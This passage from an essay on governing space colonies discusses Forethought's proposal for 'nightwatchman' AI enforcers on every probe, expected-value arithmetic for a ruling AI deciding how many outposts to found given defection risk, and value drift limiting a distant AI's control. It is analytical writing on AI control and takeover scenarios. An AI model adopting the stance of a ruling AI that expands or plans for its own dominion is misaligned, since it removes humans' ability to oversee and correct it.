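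An AI or a government could also collect distant resources without settling anywhere. *Governments Might Prefer Bringing Resources Back to the Solar System* suggests sending machines to bring energy and matter home, where the government can still control how people use them. Moving the resources would waste some of them, and unattended machines would be easier to attack than a settlement. The machines must also be unable to found a settlement, which is hard to guarantee if they can copy themselves. A commenter adds that a government that could permanently fix its settlers' values would have less reason to bring anything back.

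The most developed proposal is in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organization Forethought. Forethought accepts that punishment from a distance would fail. Someone in the Andromeda galaxy could break an agreement with someone on Earth and collect the benefits for two million years before the news arrived. Under the condition for repeated cooperation given earlier, a threat of punishment that far in the future would deter almost nobody.

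Forethought therefore wants every probe to carry its own enforcer, a very capable AI called a nightwatchman. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that does little more than protect rights. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in the new colony. It would let the inhabitants govern themselves but stop them from seizing others' resources, creating suffering on a vast scale or building weapons that threaten everyone. It would also stop any probe from leaving without its own nightwatchman.

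This replaces remote supervision with local supervision, so delay matters much less. But the plan doesn't include a way to make a nightwatchman trustworthy. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules. A bad set of rules could also be very hard to change once copies were spread across the galaxy.

### How many outposts are worth the risk

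Both sides accept that an outpost will occasionally defect, but they disagree about what happens next. A simple calculation shows how much the answer matters. Suppose a ruling AI has N outposts, each of which adds one unit of value and defects independently with probability p.

If a defection destroys only the outpost where it happens, the expected value is N(1 − p), which grows without limit as the AI adds outposts. If any defection destroys everything, the AI keeps its N units only if every outpost stays loyal, so the expected value is

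N(1 − p)^N.

Adding one more outpost multiplies the expected value by (1 − p)(N + 1)/N, which is greater than 1 only while N is less than 1/p − 1. The expected value therefore peaks when N is about 1/p. The table shows both cases when p is 1 in 10,000.

| Outposts | Expected value if a defection destroys one outpost | Expected value if a defection destroys everything | Chance that no outpost defects |
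|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 3,679 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 49,995 | 337 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 99,990 | 5 | 0.005% |

With 10,000 outposts, the AI has the highest expected value but a 63 percent chance of losing everything. To have a 99 percent chance of survival, it would have to stop at 100.

If the home system is worth H outposts and a defector could destroy it as well, the best number of new outposts falls to about 1/p − H. An AI whose home was worth 4,000 outposts should add about 6,000, and one whose home was worth 10,000 should add none. This is the strongest case for staying home, and it applies best to an AI that already has most of what it wants.

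The two cases in the table are extremes. Suppose a defector always destroys 1,000 outposts, including its own, before its neighbors stop it. Each outpost then has about a 90 percent chance of surviving, however many outposts there are, so expected value still grows without limit as the hierarchy expands. But if a defector destroys a tenth of the whole hierarchy, expected value peaks at about 100,000 outposts. Surrounding a defector therefore removes the limit only if the damage stays roughly constant as the hierarchy grows.

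Some harms might be impossible to contain. Physicists have considered whether empty space could decay into a different state, in a bubble that would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything inside it. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that someone with mature technology could trigger this deliberately. If so, one defector could destroy everything within reach. Forethought therefore wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and all time, to be far below one. With 100 billion outposts, keeping that number to 0.01 would require a failure rate of 1 in 10 trillion for each outpost.

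The probability of defection also builds up over time. If each outpost has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting per century, the chance over 10,000 years is about 1 percent, and the best number of outposts falls from 10,000 to about 100.

The calculation also assumes that outposts defect independently. If they were so alike that all or none would defect, the chance of disaster would be p however many there were. Expected value would then grow without limit as outposts were added, even though a single defection would be fatal. This affects the choice Forethought describes between one nightwatchman design and several. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw. If any flawed nightwatchman could let its colony destroy everything, using ten designs instead of one would raise the risk of disaster from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent. If the damage would stay local, ten designs would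 be safer because they are very unlikely to all fail together.

### When distance protects the center

Very distant outposts cannot harm the center, because nothing they send can ever reach it. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a signal that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies within a certain distance. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, found that if a civilization spreads faster than about 26 percent of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupies can never reach the home galaxy.

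We can recover this figure with a short calculation, using distances that leave out the stretching of space. Let D be the greatest distance that light leaving today can ever cover. Settlers who travel at a fraction v of the speed of light can cover at most vD. By the time they reach a galaxy at distance r, light could have covered r/v, so a signal they send home can cover only the remaining D − r/v. It gets there if

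r ≤ D − r/v, or r ≤ vD/(1 + v).

The galaxies that can signal home therefore fill a share 1/(1 + v)³ of the final volume, which is one half when v is 0.26 and 15 percent when v is 0.9.

By Bostrom's definition, no singleton could include both the home galaxy and these distant ones, so delay limits the size of any hierarchy that depends on reports to the top. The distant galaxies are useless to a ruling AI that wants control for itself, but one that only wants something to exist, such as paper clips, can send agents that share its goal even though it will never hear from them again.

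A comment on another forum post, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, suggests that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light might outrun a catastrophe. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have lost contact, since a failure in one galaxy could no longer spread to others. But a civilization would first have to survive the long period when all its outposts could still reach each other.

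### Whether alignment has limited the size of states

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that the ability to align members has always limited how large states, firms and empires can grow. His use of "alignment" includes laws, money, religion, ideology and anything else that gets people to work for a common aim. A larger territory supplies more resources and bigger armies, which can conquer more territory. Without coordination problems, he thinks, one state would have kept growing until it controlled everything. He also claims that large empires almost always collapse because of internal politics rather than an outside threat.

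Some evidence fits the idea that better communication allows larger governments. The largest states now have more than 1.4 billion people, while the Roman Empire had perhaps 60 million at its height, and writing, printing and the telegraph all came before or during periods of larger government. *Xenology* notes that distance weakens a government by slowing its messages and by making it harder to move the means of control, such as troops. Sending messages and moving troops have both become much easier since Roman times.

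Other evidence fits less well. Forethought cites an observation by Kevin Kohler that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. By this standard a government could easily rule the whole solar system, since a signal reaches Neptune in about four hours, but not even the nearest star. (If its agents worked 1,000 times as fast as people, three months of their activity would take about two hours, and its reach would end before Uranus.)

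Yet three months was not a fixed limit. Britain lost its American colonies, which were one or two months away, but kept Australia, which was farther. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than 300 years, although the voyage from Manila to Mexico alone usually took four months or more, and letters still had to cross the Atlantic. An empire could survive very long delays if its ruler accepted much less control. When an order didn't suit local conditions, for example, Spanish officials overseas could reply "I obey but do not comply", which let them accept the king's authority while suspending his instruction.

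Faster communication has not always produced larger states either. The telegraph connected Britain to most of its empire in the 19th century, and the empire broke up in the 20th, when communication was faster still. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Millidge could answer that newspapers and radio also helped colonized peoples to organize, so alignment improved more within each nation than across the empire. This may be true, but it makes the claim difficult to test, because without a measure of alignment that is separate from size, a state of any size can be explained by how well aligned it was.

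The claim about collapse is also too strong. The Mongols conquered Song China in 1279, and Spain conquered the Aztec Empire in 1521. Internal divisions helped the Spanish, who had many local allies, and historians often cannot separate internal from external causes. States can also stop growing because they reach an ocean or an equally strong neighbor. Alignment has probably been one important limit on the size of states, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main one.

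Ćirković draws the opposite lesson from history, that small states are the norm. He lists city-states from Greece to the Maya and counts no more than two dozen empires, though he admits this is his weakest argument. His count gives a city of 10,000 people the same weight as an empire of 50 million. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, he and Robert Bradbury even doubt that anything in human history resembles the usual path of an advanced civilization.

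Millidge's argument about the future, which depends less on history, is that a ruler can control very distant agents only if they stay faithful without correction. Otherwise, the size of the region it controls depends on how quickly its agents' values diverge. Suppose drift becomes impossible to correct after T years. News of the drift has to reach the ruler and a correction has to travel back, so the ruler can control outposts up to T/2 light-years away. If T is 100 years, that distance is about 50 light-years, and the region contains roughly 2,000 stars. If drift is ten times slower, the ruler can reach up to 1,000 times as many stars. To control the whole Milky Way from its center, the ruler would need agents that remained correctable for about 100,000 years. The limit disappears if each outpost can correct its own drift, for example by comparing several stored copies of the original AI.
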